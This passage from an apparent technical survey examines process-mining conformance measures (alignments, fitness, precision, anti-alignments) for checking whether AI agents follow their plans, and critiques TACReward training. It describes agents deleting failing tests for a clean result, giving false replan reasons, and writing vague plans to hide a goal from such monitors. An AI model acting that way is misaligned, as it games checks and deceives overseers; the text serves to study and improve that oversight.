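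The plan-quality judge offers some protection because it checks whether each replan has a stated reason and responds to the problem that prompted it. But an agent could give a reason such as "the test is outdated" even if it were false. It is safer to log each replan as an event and report two comparisons of the logged actions, one with the plan active at each step and one with the original plan. A large gap between the two results shows a reviewer where to read. If a person approved the original plan, the second comparison shows whether the agent did what they approved.

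### Why the kappa values differ so much

Raw agreement can flatter a matcher. If 90% of runs diverge, two raters who each say "diverged" nine times out of ten, at random, will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

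| Study | What the raters labelled | Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 320 single actions, by phase | Rules and two people | 0.99 |
| Jia and colleagues | 59 whole runs, adherence score | Judge and human score | 0.77 |
| Oota and colleagues | 100 whole runs, order kept or not | Rules and each of two people | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| Oota and colleagues | The same 100 runs | The two people | 0.35 |

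The two people in the last row agreed on 71 of the 100 runs. Their kappa was 0.35, which implies they would have agreed on about 55 by chance alone.

Much of the difference between 0.99 and 0.35 comes from how much had to be judged at once. Liu and colleagues asked which of a few broad phases a single action belongs to, while Oota and colleagues asked whether an entire run kept to a plan, which requires a decision about every step. If two people agreed on each step 95% of the time, independently, they would agree on all six steps of a plan only 74% of the time. The steps were also vaguer. One plan begins "look around and identify the location of a pillow", and reasonable people can disagree about whether walking to the sofa counts as doing that.

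Liu and colleagues' sampling also made the task easier. They took the first occurrence of each phase in 20 runs for each of four models. Four phases in 80 runs make 320 actions, so every sampled run must have contained all four phases. The sample left out later and messier actions, along with everything the rules had labelled "General". The 0.99 is therefore good evidence that people agree with the rules the first time they assign a phase, but little evidence of whether the rules miss actions that belong to a phase.

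The 0.77 doesn't show that judges work better than rules, because Jia and colleagues used different agents from Oota and colleagues, scored on a graded scale, and gave the judge examples that people had labelled. Their human scores were also produced by one person and checked by another, whereas Oota and colleagues' annotators worked independently.

Oota and colleagues point out that their rules agree with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other, and suggest that this counts against a systematic bias in the rules. I think the comparison is fair but is weak evidence against bias. Kappa measures how often raters disagree, not in which direction, so rules that were consistently stricter than both people could produce the same values. Ruling this out would require knowing how many of the 100 runs the rules and each person passed. Until then, a verdict on any single run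 from this kind of check is about as dependable as one person's opinion, with which a second person would disagree nearly three times in ten.

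## Alignments and the fitness score

Once an evaluator has labelled the events and written a model of the plan, a program can compare the events with the model. The main methods are token replay and alignments. Both are easiest to follow when the plan is drawn as a Petri net, a diagram with exact rules about which steps can come next.

### The plan as a Petri net

A Petri net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes, with arrows between them. In a net for a plan, each transition is a step. Places hold tokens, which show how far a run has got. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds a token. Firing takes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place that the transition points to. The marking is the position of all the tokens at a given moment.

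The plan from the running example (read the code, write a failing test, patch, run the tests) makes a simple line:

start → **N** → q₁ → **R** → q₂ → **P** → q₃ → **V** → end

A run begins with one token in "start" and is complete when the only token is in "end". At first only N can fire, which moves the token to q₁. Then only R can fire, and so on.

Nets can also express choices, loops and steps that can happen in any order. Suppose the agent must read the bug report and the code, in either order, before writing a test. The net then opens with a silent transition, one that matches no logged action. It takes the token from "start" and puts a token in front of each reading step. R can happen only after both steps have left a token. A silent transition from the place after V back to the place before P would let the agent patch and test again.

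### Token replay and its weaknesses

In 2008, Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, measured fit by playing a log through a net. Their program fires the transition for each event in turn. If a transition lacks a token, the program adds one, counts it as missing and carries on. At the end it counts the tokens left behind. For a single trace with $m$ missing, $r$ remaining, $c$ consumed and $p$ produced tokens, the score is

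$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{c}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

Trace A is N, P, X, V, where X is the deletion of a failing test. Rozinat and van der Aalst assume that the analyst first removes events that match no step of the model, which removes X. N then fires normally and leaves a token in q₁. P needs a token in q₂, which only R could have put there, so the program adds one. V fires, and the token in q₁ remains. The program counts one missing, one remaining, four consumed and four produced tokens, including the token that starts the run and the one removed at the end, so the score is 0.75. Trace B (R, N, P, V) also has one missing and one remaining token, but five consumed and five produced, so it scores 0.80.

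The deletion does not affect trace A's score, but it would affect a separate measure that Rozinat and van der Aalst call log coverage, because only three of the four events in trace A match a step of the plan.

Token counts are good at showing where a problem is. In an invented log of 1,459 insurance claims, 51 claims skipped a required consultation with an expert, and the leftover and missing tokens were concentrated on either side of that step. The overall score was a nearly perfect 0.995, even though the consultation was skipped for a fifth of the 252 high-value claims, the only ones that required it.

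The method is weaker at measuring how large a divergence is. As Rozinat and van der Aalst acknowledge, skipping several steps in a row produces one missing and one remaining token, the same as skipping a single step. In a plan of twenty sequential steps, a run that skips one step scores 0.95 and a run that skips ten in a row scores 0.91. The score drops only because the shorter run moves fewer tokens.

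Silent transitions cause errors in the other direction. *Towards Robust Conformance Checking* (Adriansyah, van Dongen and van der Aalst) describes a log generated by simulating a net, so every run in it conformed. Replaying the log on the same net still gave a score below 100%, because the net had silent transitions that let a run take any combination of branches. More generally, replay does not look for the smallest set of errors that would account for a trace, as *Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and colleagues, 2020) points out.

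### Pairing the trace with a run of the plan

Adriansyah, van Dongen and van der Aalst proposed a replacement in *Conformance checking using cost-based fitness analysis* (2011). It reports which activities a run skipped and which it inserted. To find them, a program builds an alignment, which pairs the trace with one complete run of the plan, using three kinds of move:

- In a **synchronous move**, the trace and the plan take the same step together.
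- In a **log-only move**, the trace has an action that the plan's run lacks, so the agent added something.
- In a **model-only move**, the plan's run has a step that the trace lacks, so the agent skipped something.

With ≫ for a gap, the natural alignment of trace A is:

| Trace A | N | ≫ | P | X | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | N | R | P | ≫ | V |

Without its gaps, the top row must be exactly the trace, and the bottom row must be a run that the plan allows from start to finish. Many alignments satisfy this. One could even list the whole trace as additions and then the whole plan as omissions. To choose between them, the analyst gives each move $(x, y)$ a cost $\delta(x, y)$ and adds up the costs of an alignment $\gamma$:

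$$\delta(\gamma) = \sum_{(x,y) \in \gamma} \delta(x,y)$$

An optimal alignment has the lowest total cost. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, 2012) set out the standard cost function, in which a synchronous move costs 0 and a log-only or model-only move costs 1. Silent transitions also cost 0, which removes the false alarms of token replay. The alignment above is optimal for trace A, with a total cost of 2.

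Trace B also costs 2, although the agent did everything in the plan and nothing else:

| Trace B | R | N | ≫ | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | ≫ | N | R | P | V |

Alignments have no move for a swap, so the early test counts once as an addition and once as an omission. An alignment that treats N as the misplaced step instead has the same cost, and such ties cause problems when measuring precision.

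When a plan allows many runs, the program also has to pick the closest one, and its choice can affect what a reviewer learns. Suppose the plan is to read the code (N), write a test (R), and then patch (P) and run the tests (V) one or more times. The agent does N, R, P, V, P, so its last patch is untested. This trace is one move away from two permitted runs. It has one more patch than N, R, P, V and one fewer test run than N, R, P, V, P, V. Both alignments are optimal, and a program that prints only one of them may report the extra patch but not the missing test run.

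### Finding the cheapest alignment

The program can find an optimal alignment without listing every possible one. It can combine the plan and the trace into one graph, in which each state records the plan's marking and the number of logged events processed so far. Every legal move leads from one state to another and has a length equal to its cost. An optimal alignment is a shortest path from the initial state to the state where both the plan and the trace are finished.

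For the four-step plan and a four-event trace, the map is a grid of 5 × 5 = 25 states. A log-only move goes one state along the trace, a model-only move goes one state along the plan, and a synchronous move goes one state diagonally, which is possible only where the labels match. The best path for trace A goes diagonally for N, along the plan for R, diagonally for P, along the trace for X, and diagonally for V.

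Programs usually search this map with A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. It ranks each state by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and it finds an optimal path as long as the estimate is never too high. One safe estimate counts the labels that appear in only one of the remaining parts of the plan and trace. For trace A, this gives 2 at the start (R is only in the plan and X only in the trace), which is the correct cost. For trace B, it gives 0 because both sides have the same labels, so the program has to search to find the cost of the swap.

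Parallel steps make the map grow quickly. Reißner and colleagues note that four parallel tasks can happen in 24 orders and eight in 40,320. A search that merges equal states doesn't have to treat each order separately, but with eight tasks it must still distinguish 256 possible sets of completed tasks. On 40 event logs from real organisations, the established alignment methods took more than 5 seconds in about half of cases and more than 10 seconds in about a quarter. Because alignments scale poorly, Berti and van der Aalst (2020) returned to token replay and made it faster in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*.

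In *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) worked out how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. For different classes of plan, they studied how hard it is to decide whether a trace has an alignment within a given cost.

| Class of plan | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nested sequences, choices and loops, with no parallel steps | Polynomial time |
| The same with parallel steps, each label used only once | Polynomial time |
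| The same with parallel steps and repeated labels | NP-complete |
| Safe and sound workflow nets | PSPACE-complete |
| Petri nets without restrictions | Ackermann-hard |

Polynomial time means the work grows moderately with the size of the input. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Ackermann-hard problems can take longer than any fixed tower of exponentials. A workflow net is a Petri net with one start and one end. It is sound if every run can finish properly and every step is possible in some run. It is safe if no place ever holds more than one token.

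Most plans a single agent writes are probably in the first two rows. They are short and mostly sequential, and repeating "run the tests" does no harm if the repeats are not in parallel branches. A system with many subagents is harder. If ten subagents each search, read and write at the same time, and the log shows only those three labels, the program has to work out which event belongs to which subagent. Schwanen and van der Aalst's hardness proofs use the same kind of problem, deciding whether a string of letters could come from interleaving several words. Putting the subagent's name in the label, as Fournier and colleagues did with their calculator program, removes this ambiguity. A fixed limit on the number of tokens also keeps the problem polynomial. A plan with 30 places and at most three tokens has at most 31³ = 29,791 markings.

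### From cost to fitness

A cost of 2 is serious in a four-step plan and minor in one with two hundred steps. Van der Aalst and colleagues therefore divide the optimal cost by the worst possible one:

$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of an optimal alignment}}{\text{cost of the worst case}}$$

In the worst case, no event matches the plan, and the alignment contains every event as a log-only move, followed by the lowest-cost complete run of the plan as model-only moves. This alignment is always available, so the optimal cost cannot exceed its cost, and fitness stays between 0 and 1.

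Traces A and B both have four events, and the plan has four steps, so the worst case is 4 + 4 = 8. Both traces have an optimal cost of 2:

$$1 - \frac{2}{8} = 0.75$$

The run with the deleted test and the run with two swapped steps get the same fitness score. Fitness still reflects the deletion. Without it, trace A would have been N, P, V, with a cost of 1, a worst case of 7 and a fitness of 0.86. Adherence, the share of the plan's steps that the agent carried out, would be 3 of 4 with or without the deletion.

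Alignments also correct token replay's problem with consecutive omissions. In the straight twenty-step plan, skipping one step gives an alignment fitness of 0.97 and skipping ten in a row gives 0.67, whereas token replay gave 0.95 and 0.91.

Long runs are still a problem. Suppose the plan lets the agent read as many files as it likes before writing the test. If the agent reads 37 files, skips the test, patches and validates, the run has 39 events and a cost of 1. The worst-case cost is 39 + 4 = 43, so the fitness is 0.98. If the agent skips the same test after reading one file, the fitness is 0.86. Reading more files raises the score even though the omission is just as important, and coding agents read a lot.

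The fitness score for a whole log can be much higher than the share of runs that followed the plan exactly. Van der Aalst and colleagues compared 1,391 reimbursement requests with a model that allowed only one sequence of steps. Only 455 requests, about a third, followed it exactly, but the fitness was 0.8 because the other requests shared many of the same steps.

### Severity weights

With unit costs, deleting a failing test counts the same as listing a folder that the plan didn't mention. The program uses only an event's label, and the standard cost function gives all labels the same weight. Anyone who thinks some divergences matter more has to supply that judgement.

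Suppose the evaluator raises the cost of X to 5. Trace A now costs 1 for the skipped test and 5 for the deletion. The worst case also rises, because it includes X as a log-only move, to 8 for the trace plus 4 for the plan:

$$1 - \frac{6}{12} = 0.5$$

Trace B contains no X and keeps its score, so the two runs finally separate.

| | Token replay | Alignment, unit costs | Alignment, X costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
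| Trace A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Trace B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The weight appears in both parts of the fraction, so the score falls more and more slowly as the weight rises. With a weight of $w$, trace A has a fitness of $6/(7+w)$, which reaches 0.2 only when the weight is 23. Weights don't solve the problem of long runs either. If an agent reads 37 files, writes the test, patches, deletes an existing test (a move with weight 5) and validates, its fitness is 1 − 5/49, or about 0.90. Trace B deleted nothing, yet its fitness is only 0.75. It is safer to report the total cost and the moves that add to it alongside the score.

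An analyst usually sets the weights by hand, using knowledge of the process. For example, Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025) note in *Federated Conformance Checking* that skipping a payment may be worse than sending too many letters. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that penalise only added actions, and others that set a very high penalty for omitting milestone steps. An analyst can also let similar activities match at a reduced penalty. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest a penalty of 0.8 for matching a thorough examination of a request with a casual one. For a coding agent, a text search could similarly match opening a file with little or no penalty.

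To set weights, business analysts can draw on auditors, managers and years of experience of what goes wrong, but agent developers often have to guess. Developers also have to think of the dangerous action in advance and give it its own label. If the deletion falls under a catch-all label, as it probably would with the rules of Liu and colleagues, no weight can single it out. A label's weight also applies whatever the circumstances, so an innocent deletion gets the same penalty of 5 as one meant to get a clean result.

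Weights can also have unintended effects, such as raising the score of an agent that left a patch untested. With unit costs, the agent that did N, R, P, V, P under the plan that allows repeated rounds of patching and testing has a fitness of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. A developer who worries about untested code might raise the cost of omitting V to 5. The program then classifies the last patch as an addition, which still costs 1, rather than classifying V as omitted. The worst case rises from 9 to 13, so the fitness goes up to 0.92. To prevent this, the developer would also have to raise the cost of an extra patch.

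### Plans written as rules

Many instructions to agents are rules, such as "never deploy before testing", rather than sequences of steps. Process miners call a model made of such rules declarative. In *Conformance checking*, Dunzer and Matzner (2019) write that a declarative model defines what is not allowed, whereas a procedural model, such as a Petri net, defines what is allowed. A set of rules therefore permits any action it doesn't mention, while an action missing from a Petri net counts as a divergence. Dunzer and Matzner reviewed 37 publications on conformance checking and found that few covered declarative models.

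Rehse and colleagues list three common types of rule. Cardinality rules limit how often an activity may happen, response rules require one activity to follow another, and exclusiveness rules forbid two activities in the same run. The fitness of a trace then depends on the number of violations relative to the number of rules. One reasonable translation of the four-step plan has five rules:

1. Read the code at least once.
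2. Read the code before patching.
3. Write a failing test before patching.
4. Run the tests after patching.
5. Never delete a test.

Trace A breaks rules 3 and 5 and scores 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Trace B breaks none and scores 1. Most reviewers would agree more with this ranking than with the tie under unit costs. But the ranking depends on the modeller's choice to forbid deletion and to allow reading and test-writing in either order. Adding five rules that the agent could not have broken would raise trace A's score to 0.8.

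The terms "before" and "after" also need exact definitions. Under one definition that Rozinat and van der Aalst give, x "always precedes" y if, in every run that contains y, x happened at some earlier time. An agent that tests, patches and then deploys satisfies this reading of "never deploy before testing", although it deploys code it has not tested. The developer probably meant that no patch may come between the last test run and the deployment. Similarly, under their definition of "always follows", the run N, R, P, V, P satisfies the rule that tests follow patches, because one test run followed one patch.

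A rule can also hold because nothing happened. For example, an agent that stops immediately satisfies a rule against deploying before testing. Of the five rules above, rule 1 would certainly catch that agent, but rules 2, 3 and 5 would not. Compliance scores for agents reflect many of these choices.

### Checking a run while it is under way

A program can check "never deploy before testing" when the agent asks to deploy, and block the action. It can't report a violation of "run the tests after patching" until the run ends, because the agent may still run them. Ordinary alignments have the same difficulty. If the agent has so far read the code and patched it, comparing N, P with the complete plan gives a cost of 2, for the missing R and the missing V, even though V isn't due yet. Schwanen and van der Aalst note that one can adapt alignments to unfinished traces by not penalising gaps at the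 end, which here reduces the cost to 1.

Vitale, Flammini and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting software monitors for control-flow anomaly detection through large language models*, built a monitor of this general kind for conventional software. They applied it to the procedure that a train's computer follows at the start of a journey under the European rail control standard. They wrote a Python prototype and a Petri net of the procedure, and had language models insert the logging commands. The monitor aligns each trace with the net and then classifies the trace as normal or anomalous.

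They compared several ways of making that decision. The simplest flags any run whose fitness falls below a threshold. Another uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal examples, and flags runs it reproduces badly. Its input was the run's fitness and a count of the mismatches for each activity. To create anomalies, they simulated runs of the procedure and made an average of three random changes to each. The table shows the share of altered runs that each method flagged.

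| Change to the run | Fitness threshold | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Removed activities | 27.6% | 94.0% |
| Added unknown activities | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Swapped activities | 77.2% | 96.0% |

The way alignments are scored probably explains much of the first column. The normal runs had an average fitness of only 0.88, partly because the inserted logging missed or duplicated some activities, so the threshold had to be low. In a fixed plan of thirteen steps, removing three gives a fitness of 0.87 and adding three unknown ones gives 0.90, both close to the normal average. Swapping two steps that are not neighbours adds four mismatches, so three swaps can lower the fitness to about 0.54. A fitness threshold is therefore best at catching changes like the one in trace B and worst at catching unplanned actions like the deletion in trace A.

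The counts for each activity help because they record where the mismatches are. But the autoencoder's results may overstate how well it detects alterations. The normal runs came from the prototype, with its imperfect logging, while the altered runs started as clean simulations, so a detector could do well partly by telling the two sources apart. The results show some sign of this. Under the random procedure Vitale and colleagues describe, about 5% of the "altered" runs should have received no changes, yet a third method, based on clustering, flagged 99.6% of the altered runs.

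A developer could build a similar monitor for an instructed plan that an agent follows thousands of times, since the monitor could learn from the normal runs. A declared plan is new in every run, so the monitor would have no record of which mismatches are normal. It would have to rely on weights and rules the developer chose before seeing the plan.

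## Precision and the problem of vague plans

An agent that writes its own plan can get perfect fitness by committing to very little. Suppose it declares, "I will read code, write tests, patch and run tests as needed." A fair model of this plan allows any of the four steps at any time, any number of times. Every run of those steps then has a fitness of 1, even one that patches the code twenty times and never tests it. If the agent instead declares that it will "take whatever steps are needed", the model must also allow deleting a failing test (X), so trace A fits perfectly.

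Process miners call such a model a flower model, because its Petri net has one place in the middle and a ring of transitions around it. They encountered the problem in programs that derive a model from a log. Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019) point out in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* that it is very easy to build a model that fits every observed run and gives no insight into the process. A bank has little reason to write its loan procedure this way, but an agent might write a vague plan because it takes little effort, is hard to violate, and leaves room for a hidden goal.

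### Counting the options at each step

Precision is the usual safeguard. It compares the steps that the log shows at each point with the steps that the plan allowed there. In the version that Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, use, $E$ is the collection of events in the trace. For each event $e$, $en_M(e)$ is the set of steps that the plan allowed just before $e$, and $en_L(e)$ is the set of steps that the log shows after the same earlier steps. The score is the average ratio of their sizes:

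$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{|en_L(e)|}{|en_M(e)|}$$

A single run logs one step at each point, so the numerator of each fraction is 1. The table compares three plans with the trace N (read), R (write a failing test), P (patch), V (run the tests).

| Plan | N | R | P | V | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four steps in that order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four, each once, in any order | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.52 |
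| Any of the four at any time | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

All three plans have a fitness of 1 on this trace, so only precision separates them.

Precision mostly describes the plan, and fitness is still necessary to see what the agent did with it. Under the strict four-step plan, trace A (N, P, X, V) has a fitness of 0.75. To find its precision, a program usually replaces the trace with the closest run that the plan allows, which is N, R, P, V, and the precision is therefore 1. Under a plan that allows N, R, P, V and X at any time, trace A has a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0.2. Analysts often combine the two scores into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

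$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{fitness} \times \text{precision}}{\text{fitness} + \text{precision}}$$

This gives 0.86 for the strict plan that the agent broke and 0.33 for the vague plan that it kept.

Precision scores depend heavily on the labels. On a single run, a plan that allows anything at any time scores 0.25 with four labels and 0.05 with twenty. Coarse labels can also hide vagueness completely. If the evaluator models "fix the bug" as one step and gives every action in the run that label, the plan is a strict sequence of length one and its precision is 1. The score drops only when the evaluator replaces "fix the bug" with the finer actions it permits.

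Precision also depends on the formula. Some measures divide the total number of options taken by the total number allowed over the whole run, while others average the precision of each event. The plan "all four, each once, in any order" allows 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 options and the agent takes 4, so the first method gives 0.40 and the second gives 0.52. Two reported precisions are comparable only if they use the same formula and the same labels.

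### One plan, one run

In a business log, thousands of cases follow one procedure. If the procedure lets a customer pay by card or by transfer, some customers will use each, so the choice doesn't lower precision. An agent usually carries out its declared plan only once, so it can't take both branches of a choice.

Suppose the plan is to read the code (N), then either write a new test (R) or extend an existing one (E), then patch the code (P) and run the tests (V). The agent does N, R, P, V. At the second step, the plan allowed two actions and the agent took one, so that step scores 1/2 and the precision is (1 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. The agent did nothing wrong, and it was sensible for the plan to allow both actions because the agent could not know which kind of test it needed until it had read the code.

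Suppose a different plan has the agent read, write a test and patch, and then lets it delete a failing test before running the rest. The agent doesn't delete a test and again does N, R, P, V. The precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4, which is also 0.875. Precision depends on how many options the plan allows, not on what they are, much as fitness with unit costs doesn't depend on which step the agent added. A harmless freedom can even lower precision far more than a dangerous one. A plan to read five files in any order has a precision of 0.46 on any single run that follows it.

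A low score from one run is therefore a reason to read the plan and see which choices it leaves open. Using the score as a target would be a mistake, because an agent could raise it by committing to a fixed sequence of actions before it knows enough to choose well.

### Repeated runs and probabilities

The obvious remedy is to run the agent on the same plan many times. If it chooses between R and E with equal probability, five runs will show both branches about 94% of the time. Rarer branches take more runs, and plans that leave the order of steps open can take many more. Four steps in any order allow 24 sequences, and an agent that chose each with equal probability would need about 91 runs on average to show them all.

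Repeated runs require more than compute. The tester has to restore the environment each time, which is easy for a code repository and hard for an agent that sends email. The tester also has to hold the plan fixed. The agent would otherwise write a new plan in each run, so the tester must save one plan and give it back to the agent. The result then describes how the agent behaves with a plan it is given, rather than one it declares.

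Adding a run that follows the plan can even lower precision. For example, a plan might be to read, write a test, do one or more rounds of patching and running the tests, and then update the documentation (D) if necessary. The run N, R, P, V has a precision of 1. If a second run needs another round of patching, the plan allows P or D after the first round, but the log shows only P there. Precision across both runs is then 0.95. Syring and colleagues give an example with a different measure, where adding a run that fits the model lowers precision from 0.857 to 0.838.

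Stochastic conformance goes further and gives every permitted run a probability. *Enjoy the Silence* (2023) describes a family of measures that treat both the log and the model as distributions over traces. These measures use the earth movers' distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If the plan gives R and E equal probability and the agent chooses R in six runs out of ten, only a tenth of the probability has to move. With one run, half of it has to move, so the single-run problem remains. The calculation can also take a lot of computation. In the paper's experiments, one of these measures used up to 50,000 traces sampled from each model.

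Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos (2020), in *An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining*, propose measuring the average number of bits needed to compress each trace using the model's probabilities. This measure penalises both unplanned runs and permitted runs that never happen. In information theory, an outcome of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A strict sequence that the agent follows would therefore take 0 bits, an even choice between R and E would take 1, and four steps in any order, with every order equally likely, would take about 4.6. These values seem more sensible for a single run than a precision of 0.52, because they grow with the number of real alternatives.

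Agents don't usually include probabilities in their plans, such as "extend an existing test, 30% likely", so an evaluator has to supply them. The evaluator could assume that all options are equally likely, which is arbitrary, or estimate the probabilities from past runs. But estimates from past runs partly describe what the agent tends to do, and the evaluator is trying to check whether it did what it said.

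Past data can be useful when many runs share an instructed plan. In *Stochastic Alignments*, Li, Polyvyanyy and Leemans (2025) match a single trace to a model with probabilities, using a parameter to balance how close a permitted run is to the trace against how likely that run is. They tested this on a travel permit process whose probabilities came from earlier cases. In one trace, an employee claimed expenses before the trip ended, and two approvals by the administration were missing. The closest permitted run was three edits away but had a probability of 0.32%. Another was four edits away and had a probability of 7.23%. Comparing the trace with this second run showed both the missing approvals and that the claim should have come after the trip. Most alignments took less than 10 seconds.

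### Scores that break their own rules

Even with plenty of runs, precision measures can give odd results. *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining* (2017) proposed axioms for precision and showed with counterexamples that no measure at the time quantified it consistently. Syring and colleagues later worked with 21 propositions about conformance measures, eight of which apply to precision. For instance, removing unused options from a model should never lower its precision, nor should adding runs that fit. Only one of the eleven precision measures they examined satisfied all eight. It replaces the number of permitted runs, which is infinite when a model has a loop, with a finite eigenvalue.

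One failure that matters for agents occurs when a trace doesn't fit the plan. The program first has to align the two, and equally good alignments can give different precisions. In an example from Syring and colleagues, every permitted run starts with *a*, continues with either *b* then *c* or *d* then *e* or *f*, and ends with *g*. The observed trace is just *a*, *g*. The program can fill the gap with *b*, *c* or with *d*, *e*, and both alignments add two steps. On the first path, the model allows five options in total and the run takes four, so the precision is 4/5 = 0.80. The second path has an extra choice between *e* and *f*, which makes six options and a precision of 4/6 = 0.67. An agent that skips the middle of its plan leaves the same ambiguity, and a program that picks one alignment arbitrarily may report either number. Using all optimal alignments removes the ambiguity, but the resulting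 measure still breaks several other propositions.

How the plan is drawn can also change the score. If a Petri net contains two transitions with the same label as alternatives, a step-by-step measure may count the unused one as an option the agent declined, even though both stand for the same action. A language model that translates a wordy plan into a Petri net could easily produce such duplicates.

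Process miners have a more basic disagreement about how a precision measure should treat runs that diverge. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) therefore leaves these runs out of its axioms for precision, although they are the ones that a reviewer of agents most needs to understand.

### Searching for the farthest permitted run

Step-by-step measures count the options that branch off the agent's path but do not follow them further. *Anti-Alignments* (Chatain, Boltenhagen and Carmona, 2019) illustrates the danger with a model of a bank's payment process. Adding a loop around the payment step would let a customer pay five times for one transfer, yet the usual precision score barely changes because the loop adds only a few options beside the observed paths.

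An alternative measure uses an anti-alignment, the permitted run farthest from everything in the log. Precision is 1 minus the anti-alignment's distance from the nearest observed trace. One version of the distance is the number of deletions and insertions needed to turn one trace into the other, divided by their combined length. For the plan "all four, each once, in any order" and the trace N, R, P, V, the farthest run is V, P, R, N. Turning it into the trace takes six edits out of a possible eight, so the precision is 0.25, compared with 0.52 from the average over events.

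A plan with a loop, such as one that lets the agent patch and test repeatedly, allows runs of any length, and the distance then approaches 1. Chatain and colleagues therefore divide the distance by $(1+\epsilon)^n$, where $n$ is the length of the permitted run and $\epsilon$ is a small number chosen by the analyst. The resulting precision depends on $\epsilon$. For the plan N, R, then one or more rounds of P and V, the trace N, R, P, V has a precision of 0.72 with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 0.55 with $\epsilon = 0.02$.

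With this penalty, adding runs that fit can never lower the score, which fixes a fault in Chatain and colleagues' earlier measure. But finding an anti-alignment is NP-complete, even with a limit on its length. On samples of 100 traces from real logs, a shortened version using the edit distance took between 8 and 11 minutes on average. Chatain and colleagues also assume that the log is fairly complete, so legitimate options that a single run leaves unused still lower the score.

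The farthest permitted run is probably more useful for reviewing a plan than the precision score. In the plan with the loophole, that run is N, R, P, X, V. A reviewer can see from it that the plan permits deleting a test, even though the precision of 0.89 looks reassuring. The reviewer could even find this problem before the agent starts, by comparing the plan with the run they expect.

### Using fitness and precision to train reasoning

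Lee and colleagues apply both scores to written reasoning in TACReward, a method for training language models on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems rewards a correct final answer, which is weak evidence about the steps in between. TACReward adds a reward between 0 and 1 for reasoning whose structure resembles that of a stronger teacher model.

The student model writes one or more solutions to a problem, and the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, writes one. Another language model labels each step as one of 20 activities, such as "Formulate Strategy", "Apply Known Formula" or "Check Validity". A standard algorithm, the Inductive Miner, derives a process model from each student solution. The program aligns the teacher's trace with this process model, calculates fitness and precision, and uses their F1 score as the reward. The student's reasoning takes the place of the plan, and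 the teacher's takes the place of the observed run.

A model mined from one solution can be vague, because the algorithm may generalise repeated steps into loops that allow many other orders. In one printed example of this effect, a student trained without TACReward had a fitness of 0.78 but a precision of only 0.20, for an F1 score of 0.32. With TACReward, fitness fell to 0.54, but precision rose to 0.67 and the F1 score to 0.60.

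Lee and colleagues also trained students on each score separately. The student trained on fitness alone wrote longer solutions, as one would expect if extra steps make the mined model more permissive, while the one trained on precision alone wrote shorter solutions. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the students scored 24.3 with fitness alone, 26.7 with precision alone and 30.7 with both.

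They then added the reward to four reinforcement learning methods, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 240 steps each time.

| Method | Without TACReward | With TACReward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 | −6.5% |
| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 | +6.1% |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 | +12.7% |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 30.7 | +79% |

The published figure for GSPO is 32.5, a gain of 89.2%, but it is an average over seven benchmarks, while the other scores in the table are averages over five. Part of the gain is also a recovery, because GSPO alone had left the model below the 19.4 it averaged before training.

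Lee and colleagues attribute the failure with PPO to the method's need for frequent feedback during a solution, when it gets only a single score at the end. The evidence for this is thin, because the fall comes from one 30-question Korean exam, on which the student went from 11 correct answers to 7. Scores on the other four benchmarks rose slightly overall. More than half of GSPO's gain comes from the same exam, where correct answers rose from 5 to 16. In a longer experiment of 3,000 steps, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 67.7 on Olympiad problems, but the comparison does not include an equally long run of GSPO alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to TACReward.

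TACReward measures how closely a student's reasoning resembles a teacher's and does not test whether that reasoning is faithful. Its labels leave out the content of each step, so a wrongly applied formula counts the same as a correctly applied one. The teacher's accuracy also had little effect on most benchmarks. Students' scores on these fell only slightly when Lee and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1, which solved 94% of the training problems, with teachers that solved about 68%. Correct solutions tend to get higher rewards than incorrect ones, but only an intervention could show whether the written steps produced the answer.

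Training on such a reward could make the written reasoning harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest replacing the teacher with a prescribed procedure, such as the steps a credit analyst should follow to assess a loan. A model trained this way would learn to write the steps in roughly the right order, and it would earn the same conformance reward whether or not those steps determined its decision.

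## How closely agents follow plans they are given

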